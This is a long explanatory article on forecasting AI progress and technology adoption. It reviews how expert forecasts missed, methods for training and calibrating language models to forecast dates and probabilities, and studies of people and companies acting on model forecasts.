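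The experts seem to have started from too low a share. It was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% for late 2025 allowed for no growth. The share rose to 5.7% in a little over a year, an increase of 39%. The experts expected almost the same growth rate, 41% a year, from 2025 to 2027. They may be right about how fast use grows and still predict every milestone a year too late.

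Here the experts misjudged diffusion, specifically how many working hours people would use the tools for. By 2025 the tools were already on sale and could help with a great deal of office work. The error in the FrontierMath forecasts was about capability, since the score depends on the best model and not on how many people use it.

Revenue is harder to classify as progress or uptake, because it rises when more people pay or each pays more, and better models can cause both. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who had been too optimistic about benchmarks, forecast about $17 billion.

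Here too an outdated starting figure did part of the damage. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Measured as ratios, the miss divides about equally:

30.4 / 16 = 1.90 = 1.36 (starting figure too low) × 1.40 (growth too slow)

The first factor is 6.4 divided by 4.7. The second is the actual growth of 4.75 times divided by the 3.4 times implied by the median forecast. So even with the right baseline, the median respondent would have forecast about $22 billion.

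Forecasts continued to miss in 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by December, and it passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* was too fast on most measures, but it also underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

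Other effects of AI on society arrived more slowly than some people expected, or have yet to arrive. AI Digest's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

One LEAP question, on self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, is close to a textbook adoption milestone. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert expects it to reach 20% by the end of 2030, and the public expects 12%. To reach 20%, the share would have to roughly double every year for six years, which would require regulators as well as engineers to keep pace.

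### How much the misses prove

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a forecaster's 5% means 5% and that it means 20%. If an event forecast at 5% then happens, the odds become four to one in favour of 20%. This large update is valid only if the person chose the question beforehand. People discuss the 5% forecast that AI would solve a Millennium problem because AI did solve one. Among twenty independent events with perfectly calibrated forecasts of 5%, the chance that at least one happens is 64%, and articles about the failure of forecasting will focus on that one.

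Several misses are stronger evidence of miscalibration than one if the questions are independent, but most of these aren't. The olympiad, FrontierMath, Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis questions all depended on how quickly AI would get better at mathematics. If a forecaster gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, the probability that five or more happen is 0.16%, so that result would be a reason to doubt the forecasts. If one breakthrough decides all ten, the probability is 10%, and ten misses are no stronger evidence than one.

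Any list of AI forecasts scored so far also has the bias towards early events that Lehmann found on Metaculus, because a question such as LEAP's about 2040 could resolve in 2026 only if the answer was yes.

Fixed-date surveys avoid this because all their questions resolve at the same time. AI Digest's survey asked for seven numerical forecasts, covering benchmarks, revenue and public concern, and five results were higher than the median forecast. If the medians were calibrated and the questions independent, five or more results would be higher 23% of the time. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in hacking, in biological and similar weapons, and in acting autonomously. The median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three happened. There was a 12% chance of that if the probabilities were right and the events independent. Neither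 result is much evidence of miscalibration.

The case for a stasis bias is stronger for LEAP. Its forecasts were too low for mathematics, programming, task length, revenue and hours of use, which don't all depend on one breakthrough. Progress on task length overtook the spring 2026 panel's forecasts after a year of similar surprises. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, even Todd's above-average forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was less than half the score AI had reached a year earlier. These misses may reflect two or three separate surprises, which is enough to suspect the bias but not to show how large it is.

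Most of the published figures are also medians, which can show whether forecasts are biased in one direction but not whether a forecaster's 10% and 90% are right. One of LEAP's best-known percentages, the 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030, is the share of panellists that experts thought would pick that scenario as the closest match in 2030, not the probability that it will happen. Someone almost certain that rapid progress won't happen could give the same number if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to overrate the progress made.

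### Whether AI is an exception

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, but adds that some experts see no anomaly to explain. If they are right, the inaccurate forecasts come from ordinary mistakes that forecasters could correct.

Todd's account of his own forecasts supports them. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise when they grow at a steady proportional rate, so that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) likewise says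 that people with good records of forecasting AI capabilities did little more than take straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously.

Extrapolating FrontierMath scores can produce an accurate forecast or a poor one, depending on the starting point. The score rose from 2% to 40.7% in 2025, which means the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) grew about 34-fold. Continuing that growth rate for nine more months gives a score of 91% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But o3 had already scored 24% in December 2024. A forecaster who started from that score would have seen the odds only double in 2025, and the same calculation would have given 55%. Only the later result showed which starting point was better.

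AI hasn't always progressed faster than forecast, either. In 2016, 352 AI scientists estimated when AI would pass 32 milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their estimates "just right" overall. If AI were inherently hard to forecast, that survey should have failed too. Experts have also underestimated solar power year after year, so this kind of error isn't unique to AI.

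The case for treating AI as an exception is stronger for single breakthroughs. Extrapolating past scores can't predict when AI will resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and the people with the most information about OpenAI's model were surprised by what it did within the week. AI may also speed up its own development, which solar panels can't do, and in that case extrapolating a steady trend would underestimate progress.

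On present evidence, most of the misses on regularly measured quantities, such as revenue and hours of use, came from predicting too little change. The remedy is to start from a current figure and lean less towards the status quo. AI forecasters could have the same bias, since Metaculus recommends leaning towards the status quo in the prompt for its own bots.

Forecasters can overcorrect for past misses. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, traders raised the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. A model that learned from 2026 to double every forecast about AI might make the same mistake, and would have a hype bias as soon as progress slowed.

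## Training a model to give calibrated dates

Developers can also try to correct a model's forecasts by training it on real outcomes. Several teams have done this with yes-or-no questions that resolve within weeks or months, and both accuracy and calibration improved. Training a model to forecast dates that are years away requires a different reward, and most of the outcomes needed to calculate it haven't happened yet.

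### Learning from outcomes

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, on 5,120 questions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a date and collect the news published up to then. A language model writes a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled days or weeks later.
2. The model in training receives the question and only the earlier news.
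3. It reasons about the question and states a probability. It does this four times, and random variation makes the answers differ.
4. A separate model, which has the later news but not the forecasts, decides whether the event happened. The reward for each forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.
5. The training program subtracts the average of the four rewards from each one. It then adjusts the model so that reasoning with an above-average reward becomes more likely and the rest less likely.

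Suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22. Subtracting their average leaves −0.79 for the 20% forecast and +0.59 for the 80% forecast, so the adjustment favours higher forecasts. If the event doesn't happen, it favours lower ones by the same amounts. One outcome therefore pushes the model towards an extreme, and calibration comes only from averaging over many questions. If 30% of similar events happen, the average reward is about −0.64 for forecasts of 20% and 40%, −0.79 for 60% and −1.19 for 80%.

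The table shows the results of this experiment and two similar ones. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards, and the last row gives the result for the logarithmic one. Lower is better in both columns of scores.

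| Model | Test questions | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 written from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 965 written from news | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |

These gains are large, but they start from a low level. Before training, Qwen3-32B did hardly better on the Metaculus questions than someone answering 50% every time. The DeepSeek result combines seven forecasts per question and is still well behind Polymarket's own prices, which scored 0.151. Training helped more than size, since the untrained Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large as Qwen3-32B, still scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions. Training also doesn't need a huge number of questions.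 *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a small model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 after training on about 2,100 questions.

Part of the gain probably comes from learning how often such questions resolve no. In the comparison of rewards, 27% of the training questions resolved yes, and training lowered the models' forecast probabilities. The trained model had learned more than this base rate, since always answering 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved yes, would have scored 0.204. But the low rate of yes answers comes from questions about news events over 7 to 90 days. Over ten years, the same caution could become a stasis bias, as could Metaculus's advice to favour the status quo.

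Small details of the training procedure can also badly harm calibration. The standard version of the algorithm divides each group's rewards by their spread, so a group with one very large error changes the model no more than a group whose rewards barely differ. In the 2025 Polymarket experiment, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90% with that division, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it.

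*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to questions with short written answers, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. A language model wrote about 745,000 questions from news articles, and filters reduced them to 52,183. More than 40% of the questions that passed the early filters contained their own answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. In a trial with 20,000 good questions, Qwen3-8B's share of correct answers rose from 19.3% to 22.4%. Its combined score for accuracy and confidence rose from −0.009 to 0.086, on a scale where expressing no confidence in any answer scores 0.

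Only about 1% of the answers in this collection are months, and one of those is the release month of a Marvel film, which the studio had already scheduled. But the model's answers about events up to 2028 were also tested for consistency. One check uses pairs in which the first event implies the second, as reaching a milestone by 2030 implies reaching it by 2032, so the first should not get a higher probability. After training, violations of this rule fell by 67% on one measure and 39% on another. The overall improvement in consistency is less clear, because the paper's main text gives 44% and 19% while its detailed table gives 15% and 4%. The probabilities of an event and its opposite became less consistent with each other.

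### Correcting a forecast afterwards

A developer who can't retrain a model can still correct its answers. The simplest way is to fit a curve to earlier forecasts and their outcomes. If events the model rated 80% likely happened 60% of the time, the curve changes its next 80% forecast to about 60%. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Neither method can fix the order if the model rated an unlikely event above a likely one. The developer can also average several answers to the same question to reduce random variation.

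Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, also make use of people's forecasts. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model that receives a question and another model's forecast. It returns a distribution over the event's probability, a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the mean, α/(α + β), becomes the corrected forecast. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but the second is much wider, which suits a question on which people disagree. Outcomes alone can't teach the calibrator which to use, because a yes or no tests only the mean. Training therefore minimises the sum of two errors:

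−ln(probability given to the outcome) + KL(human forecasts ‖ Beta distribution)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the Beta distribution is from the spread of human forecasts. In practice the calibrator mixes five Beta distributions, so it can represent human forecasts that cluster around several different values.

Dai and colleagues trained it on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested it on 1,614 later ones. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts.

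| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's stated probability | 0.146 | 0.104 |
| Average of three answers | 0.143 | 0.100 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 |

Platt scaling, which has two parameters, achieves about four-fifths of the full calibrator's improvement in Brier score. The human crowd is less well calibrated than the corrected model, but its Brier score is half the model's. This is because people were far better at telling which events would happen, and correcting the model's probabilities can't add that information.

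The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator's advantage is clearer on unfamiliar questions. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, it reduced Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.059, while Platt scaling fitted to the original data raised it to 0.148. The version of Qwen3-32B from *Future-as-Label* had an error of 0.159, even though training had halved its error on Metaculus questions. So calibration learned on one kind of question can fail to carry over to another, and none of these tests is about technology adoption.

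*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the forecast while the system is making it. A language model extracts claims from dated news and links them where one causes, enables or prevents another. Chains that end at the event count as evidence for or against it. Claims lose weight as they age, and they lose it faster the more links separate them from the event. News from 100 days ago that directly concerns the event keeps its full weight, while the most distant claims lose 90% of theirs, apart from a bonus for claims that several documents repeat.

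CHAIN then removes chains that largely overlap and combines the rest on each side as if they were independent. Two chains with confidences of 0.3 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. If they were the same story told twice, only the stronger would count, and the result would be 0.4. The last step blends the probability from the chains with the model's own:

p = α × p_chains + (1 − α) × p_model

The weight α is larger when the chains are numerous, strong and not all on one side.

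On four sets of questions, CHAIN reduced DeepSeek-V3's average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.105 and its Brier score from 0.244 to 0.179, and raised its accuracy from 63% to 76%. Two other models improved by similar amounts. But the reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests only 128 questions per set. With ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.09 on a set that small, so the test can't distinguish CHAIN's remaining error from sampling noise. Platt scaling worsened DeepSeek-V3's calibration in these experiments, raising the error to 0.232, much as it did on Kalshi.

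A developer could fit a similar curve to dates by checking how many milestones arrived before the model's median date. But a single curve would change nothing if the model's dates were too early for some technologies and equally late for others.

### A reward for dates

Lee, Yang and colleagues note in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that training had used yes-or-no outcomes and that a question about a date can be divided into intervals. A model could give a probability for each year and another for "later or never". The reward can then be the survival-analysis score described earlier, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the arrival year or, if the milestone has not arrived by the scoring date, to "later or never". *SurvPFN* (2026), a small network for survival data, uses a weighted version of this score in training.

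Suppose that at the end of 2026, a model forecasts when each of ten similar products will reach 10% of households. By the end of 2030, three products have reached that level, one each in 2028, 2029 and 2030, and seven have not. The table compares two forecasts that the model might have given for every product.

| | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 5% |
| 2028 | 25% | 8% |
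| 2029 | 25% | 9% |
| 2030 | 15% | 10% |
| Later or never | 20% | 68% |
| Average reward, three arrivals only | −1.56 | −2.41 |
| Average reward, all ten products | −1.59 | −0.99 |

For each of the seven unresolved products, the early forecast scores ln 0.20 = −1.61 and the late one scores ln 0.68 = −0.39. Leaving these products out reverses the ranking of the two forecasts. A developer who trained only on the three products that arrived would reward the model for assigning a third of the probability to each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, and none to "later or never". With all ten products, the best forecast assigns 10% to each of those years and 70% to "later or never". Training only on products that arrived would therefore teach the model a hype bias, for the same reason that CUSP's sample of completed advances makes a perfect forecaster look late.

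A developer can get the same correction from yes-or-no questions. *SurvICL* (2026), another model for survival data, describes the usual method of dividing time into periods and counting an unresolved case only until observation stopped. For each year, the developer asks whether a product that hasn't arrived yet will arrive that year. The three successes provide 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 such questions, and the seven others provide four each, making 37. Three of the 37 answers are yes, a rate of 8.1% a year, which puts the median wait at a little over eight years. If the developer used only the three successes, the rate would be 3 in 9 and the median wait would be 1.7 years.

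This argument rests on arithmetic, and no one seems to have tested it by training a language model both ways. But Turtel and colleagues recognised the problem in their Polymarket data, where some questions could be settled early only if the answer was yes. They therefore limited their test set to questions due to close by the time they collected the data, though they don't describe taking this precaution with the training questions. Yes-or-no questions written from news mostly avoid the problem because a missed deadline counts as a no, but "when" questions answered from news reports don't, because each has an answer only if the event happened.

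No one seems to have published work that trains a language model on probability distributions over the dates of real events. The closest work is *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which applies a reward of this kind to molecular measurements and the running times of programs. A language model produces a number one digit at a time, so the probability of "later than 2030" is a sum over the possible digits. Suppose the model writes only the last two digits of a year, and gives a 25% chance that the first is 4 or more and a 60% chance that it is 3. After a 3, it gives an 80% chance that the second is above 0. The probability of a year after 2030 is then 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 73%, with no need to add up every later year separately.

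Yan and colleagues found that this training gave better probabilities for the molecular measurements, about a third of which were only upper or lower bounds. The method assumes that the reason a value is censored is unrelated to the value itself. This is true if every product has the same scoring date, but not if a statistics office stops counting a product because hardly anyone buys it, since the missing data would then be a sign that the product failed.

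The logarithmic reward ignores near misses, which is a weakness when the answer is a date. If a milestone arrives in 2031, a model gets the same reward whether it put its remaining probability on 2032 or on 2050. A reward based on the CRPS avoids this because it accounts for the distance between prediction and outcome. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, sample several numbers from a model and reward each by how much it improves the CRPS of the whole set. If the answers are 2033, 2034 and 2038 and the milestone arrives in 2035, the 2034 and 2038 answers each get a reward of 0.36, while the 2033 answer gets 0.11. The 2038 answer gets more than the 2033 one, despite being further off, because it extends the range to cover the outcome. In their test on program running times, the rank correlation between predictions and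 outcomes was 0.66 with this reward and 0.60 with one that scored each answer separately.

### Adding the record of past technologies

A language model's judgement of a product can complement a diffusion curve or a base rate (how often similar technologies succeeded). There are at least two ways to combine them, and the case for both is theoretical.

One option is to have the language model estimate what early sales can't determine, such as the market size. In the Bass model example, three market sizes fitted the first three years of data almost equally well, but they implied that half of households would own the product after 6.5 years, after 8.5 years or never. A language model could judge which size is plausible from facts such as how many homes have a garden or a garage. If it gave them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the combined forecast would be a 50% chance of reaching the milestone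 within 6.5 years of launch, an 80% chance within 8.5 years and a 20% chance of never reaching it. The ownership study by Vartanova and colleagues offers some support for combining the two methods this way. Ratings by language models halved the error in predicting how many people own a product but didn't help to predict growth, which a diffusion curve is meant to describe.

The other way is to blend probabilities, as CHAIN does. Suppose 8 of 40 comparable products reached half of households within 15 years, a base rate of 20%, and the model gives a new product a 60% chance of doing the same. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 40%. The base rate should get more weight when there are more comparable products and when they resemble the new one more closely. CHAIN's results suggest that adjusting the weight for each question is better than fixing it, but the benefit was small on some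 question sets. On one set, fixing the weight raised the calibration error only from 0.101 to 0.102.

Blending may count the same evidence twice, because the model's training data already describe many past technologies and its 60% may already reflect the base rate. The record may also leave out failures, as Wagenvoort's 120 growth curves do. If the 32 failures were missing from the example above, the base rate would be 8 out of 8.

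### Waiting for outcomes

Suppose a developer writes 5,000 questions today about milestones that each have an 8% chance of arriving in any given year. After one year, about 400 milestones would have arrived and 4,600 would not. These outcomes would be enough to correct a model that expected 20% to arrive in the first year, unless a recession or a new subsidy had affected many of them together. They would not help with later years, and the developer would have to wait until 2036 for outcomes from the tenth year. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on a continuous stream of new questions, but this gives quick feedback only about events that settle quickly.

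Developers could replace the missing outcomes with other people's forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports training small models on 512 Polymarket questions with the current price as the correct answer, so the researchers didn't have to wait for the events. But few adoption milestones have a market, and official projections are a risky substitute because a model rewarded in 2015 for matching the International Energy Agency's solar projections, for example, would have learned the agency's error.

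Past technologies are the only large source of outcomes over ten years or more, but a current model may remember them. Lee and colleagues suggest training on past events that a model recalls poorly. For adoption, these might be sales of obscure appliances or ownership figures for a single region. Developers would have to check strictly for recall, because a narrow forecast around the right date earns the highest reward whether the model predicted the date or remembered it. A model rewarded for remembering when microwave ovens became common would learn to give narrow ranges of dates, and would then be overconfident about a product launched last year.

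## What happens when people act on a model's forecast

A range of dates that is too narrow can lead to an expensive mistake even if its midpoint is right. Suppose a company plans to build a factory for electric lorry batteries, which will have enough customers once electric lorries make up a tenth of new lorry sales. Each year the factory is open before that milestone costs the company e in idle machinery and wages, and each year it is not open after the milestone costs l in lost sales. The company has to commit to an opening date d now, before anyone knows the date T when the milestone will arrive.

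### Choosing the opening date

Write F(d) for the probability that the milestone arrives by date d. Opening a day later saves a day of idle costs if the milestone comes after d, and adds a day of lost sales if it comes before. The expected cost is lowest where the two balance:

e × (1 − F(d)) = l × F(d), which gives F(d) = e / (e + l)

If a year of lost sales costs three times as much as a year of idleness (l = 3e), F(d) is 1/4. The company should open the factory on the date by which the milestone has a 25% chance of arriving, even though it will probably stand idle for a while.

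Suppose e is $10 million, l is $30 million, and the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2042. The table shows the company's expected loss if it follows each forecast. All dates refer to the start of the year.

| Forecast | Opening date | Idle costs | Lost sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2042 (correct) | 2033 | $33.8m | $11.3m | $45.0m |
| 2032 to 2044 (two years late) | 2035 | $20.4m | $31.3m | $51.7m |
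| 2028 to 2040 (two years early) | 2031 | $50.4m | $1.3m | $51.7m |
| 2034 to 2038 (right centre, too narrow) | 2035 | $20.4m | $31.3m | $51.7m |
| 2036, with no range | 2036 | $15.0m | $45.0m | $60.0m |

The late forecast and the narrow one lead to the same opening date, and each adds 15% to the expected cost. A tester who compared only median dates with outcomes would notice the problem with the late forecast but not the narrow one. The single date leads to the highest expected cost, although 2036 is exactly the middle of the true range. If l and e were equal, the company would open at the median and the narrow forecast would add no cost, so overconfidence matters most when one kind of mistake is much more expensive than the other.

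Real companies can also build in stages or wait for another year's sales figures, which reduces their losses from a bad forecast. If the milestone has less than a 25% chance of ever being reached, no opening date satisfies the formula and the company shouldn't build.

### Forecasting with a model's help

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people received a model's forecasts of adoption dates and then made decisions. The closest experiments involve forecasts of prices and other quantities a few weeks ahead.

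The largest study, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), asked 991 people six questions on 21 November 2023. Each answer was a number that would be known at the end of December, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea that month or how many roubles a dollar would buy. Each person had one of three chat assistants, assigned at random. The first was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates and giving ranges. The second was the same model with instructions to ignore base rates and be overconfident. The third, given to the comparison group, was an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

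The errors in the table are relative to how widely errors varied in the comparison group, so that the six questions count about equally.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, built to be overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

People's errors were 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is surprising because the overconfident assistant gave much worse forecasts when the researchers asked it directly. Its figure for migrants was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant.

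A question about bitcoin's hash rate, the number of calculations the network's computers perform per second, complicates the result. Many people gave answers that were far too low, and some may have confused the rate with bitcoin's price in dollars. The median answer from people with the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times higher, and so much closer to the correct figure. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data.

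People still did better with bad advice than with an assistant that gave no numbers. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing the question in numerical terms itself helps. A simpler possible explanation is that any figure of roughly the right size prevents wild guesses. That would help less with adoption dates, where most people already have a rough idea of the scale and the hard part is choosing between, say, 2033 and 2036. The experiment also had no group without an assistant, so it can't show that people forecast better with a chatbot than alone.

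*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article, describes a smaller experiment with a less encouraging result. About 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, and each privately forecast the price a month ahead. Half then discussed it in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to anyone. Everyone then gave a second forecast.

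*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. This measure is indirect, since users who copied a figure from ChatGPT would have copied its decimals too.

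The rise in optimism is the more reliable finding because the executives were randomly assigned, so either using ChatGPT or working alone probably caused it. The accuracy result depends on one stock's price in one month. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the executives who raised their forecasts would probably have been more accurate. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no current market data.

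There is independent evidence that the model was a source of the optimism. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models put too much weight on a share's recent performance, although short-run returns tend to reverse. GPT-4's average forecast was a gain of 2.2% in the next month, which would compound to about 30% a year. A chart of Nvidia's rise would trigger this bias toward recent performance. For technology adoption, the equivalent mistake would be to extend two good years of sales in a straight line. That forecast could be too high for a fad and too low for a technology whose growth is still accelerating.

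Executives may also be unusually willing to defer to a model. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that in a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees. These are self-reports and may not match what people do. Advice can also affect people who reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which advice labelled as AI lowered confidence when it contradicted their own judgment, most of all among those who didn't follow it. Perhaps a model makes people surer when it agrees with them and less sure when it doesn't. If so, a model that has learned the usual opinion about a technology will mostly make people surer of that opinion.

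### What a model's forecast replaces

A company that refuses to use a model still needs a date from somewhere, and the other sources are often poor. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* cites a survey in which finance chiefs gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside those ranges only 36% of the time. ChatGPT's ranges contained the actual return at a rate much closer to 80%, though the comparison is loose because the model forecast individual shares and the executives forecast the whole market. Outside experts often have a stake in the answer, as the hydrogen developers did when they announced plants that mostly failed to open on time.

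Models are also cheap and fast, and the best systems now roughly match professional forecasters on questions a few months ahead. The factory example gives another reason to use them. Relying on a person who gives only the exact middle of the true range costs the company $60 million, while relying on a model that gives a full range two years too late costs it $51.7 million. The model's range would have to be three years late to do as badly as the person's single date.

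Whether a model helps depends on the task, and users can't always tell in advance which tasks it will help with. In a 2023 experiment by the consulting firm BCG, about 90% of participants improved their performance on a creative product task when they used GPT-4. On a business problem outside the model's abilities at the time, those who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't. Current models are far more capable, but when they forecast an adoption date ten years away, the fluency of the answer may still be a poor sign of its accuracy.

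The economist Tim Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that forecasting is often useful because it makes experts and decision-makers think through what could happen. Accuracy scores don't measure whether people lose this benefit when they get the forecast from a model. For example, a manager who works out what would delay electric lorries learns which signs to look for, such as the number of motorway chargers. The manager wouldn't learn this from a chatbot that only answers "2036".

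### The same advice for different companies

One company's mistake does limited harm, but many companies may consult similar models. In the "trendslop" study, Romasanta and colleagues had models choose between opposing business strategies, and also tested whether the advice varied with the client. The seven choices included unique products or low prices, long-term or short-term aims, and competition or collaboration. The researchers varied the wording of the prompt and the kind of company, from start-ups to conglomerates. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that they ran 15,000 simulations in total.

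On most of the seven choices, the models favoured the same option whatever the company's situation. They preferred unique products to low prices and long-term aims to short-term ones, even for a company that might first need to survive the year. They disagreed clearly only on whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.

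A small replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, found a larger effect of context. It covers 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using four of the choices and three prompts. In some cases, specific details about the organisation completely reversed GPT-4o's recommendation. But there were only about ten runs for each combination of model, choice and prompt, so the original study is stronger evidence on how common the pattern is.

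Neither study shows that the favoured strategy was wrong, and no company acted on the advice. The studies are relevant to timing because a model can give a client an answer that seems tailored and give the client's competitors nearly the same one.

Suppose ten battery makers each choose an opening date, and each company's error typically has a size of two years (a standard deviation). If the errors are independent, some factories open early and others late, and the average opening date is typically off by 2/√10, or about 0.6 years. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

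2 × √((1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10) = 1.5 years

The whole industry is then much more likely to end up with either a row of idle factories or a shortage of batteries.

The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues contains a hint of this effect. When the bitcoin question is excluded, individuals with the overconfident assistant had smaller errors than those in the comparison group, but their median forecast had a larger error, 0.28 against 0.15. This could happen because taking a median partly cancels individual mistakes but not a mistake that everyone takes from the same assistant. When the bitcoin question is included, the median forecast of the group with the assistant had the smaller error, 0.41 against 0.55, so the experiment doesn't settle whether shared advice damages a group's forecast.

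### Do the models make the same mistakes?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that already had answers. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and puts the correlation between people's errors at typically 0.1 to 0.3.

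The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each error is the stated probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. If two people tossed separate coins to choose between 20% and 80% for each event, and half of the events happened, their forecasts would be unrelated but their errors would have a correlation of 0.74. The range for people also isn't a fair comparison, because it comes from earlier research rather than these 568 questions.

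The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models' probabilities were too high on average, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. On technology questions, the models' average excess was 25 points, the largest of the five subjects compared. That looks like a hype bias that all three share, though there were only 24 technology questions and the models are now old.

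Human forecasters had already made the same mistake. On the 16 technology questions settled before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd's probabilities were also 25 points too high. Spiro infers that models learned human biases from their training text, so people who ask a model for a second opinion may just get their own opinion back. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) seems to offer an example. A model role-playing as chief financial officers stayed as optimistic as the real ones just before a crisis, even with web search. But the prompts included up to 12 of each executive's earlier optimism scores, so some of the agreement came from the prompts.

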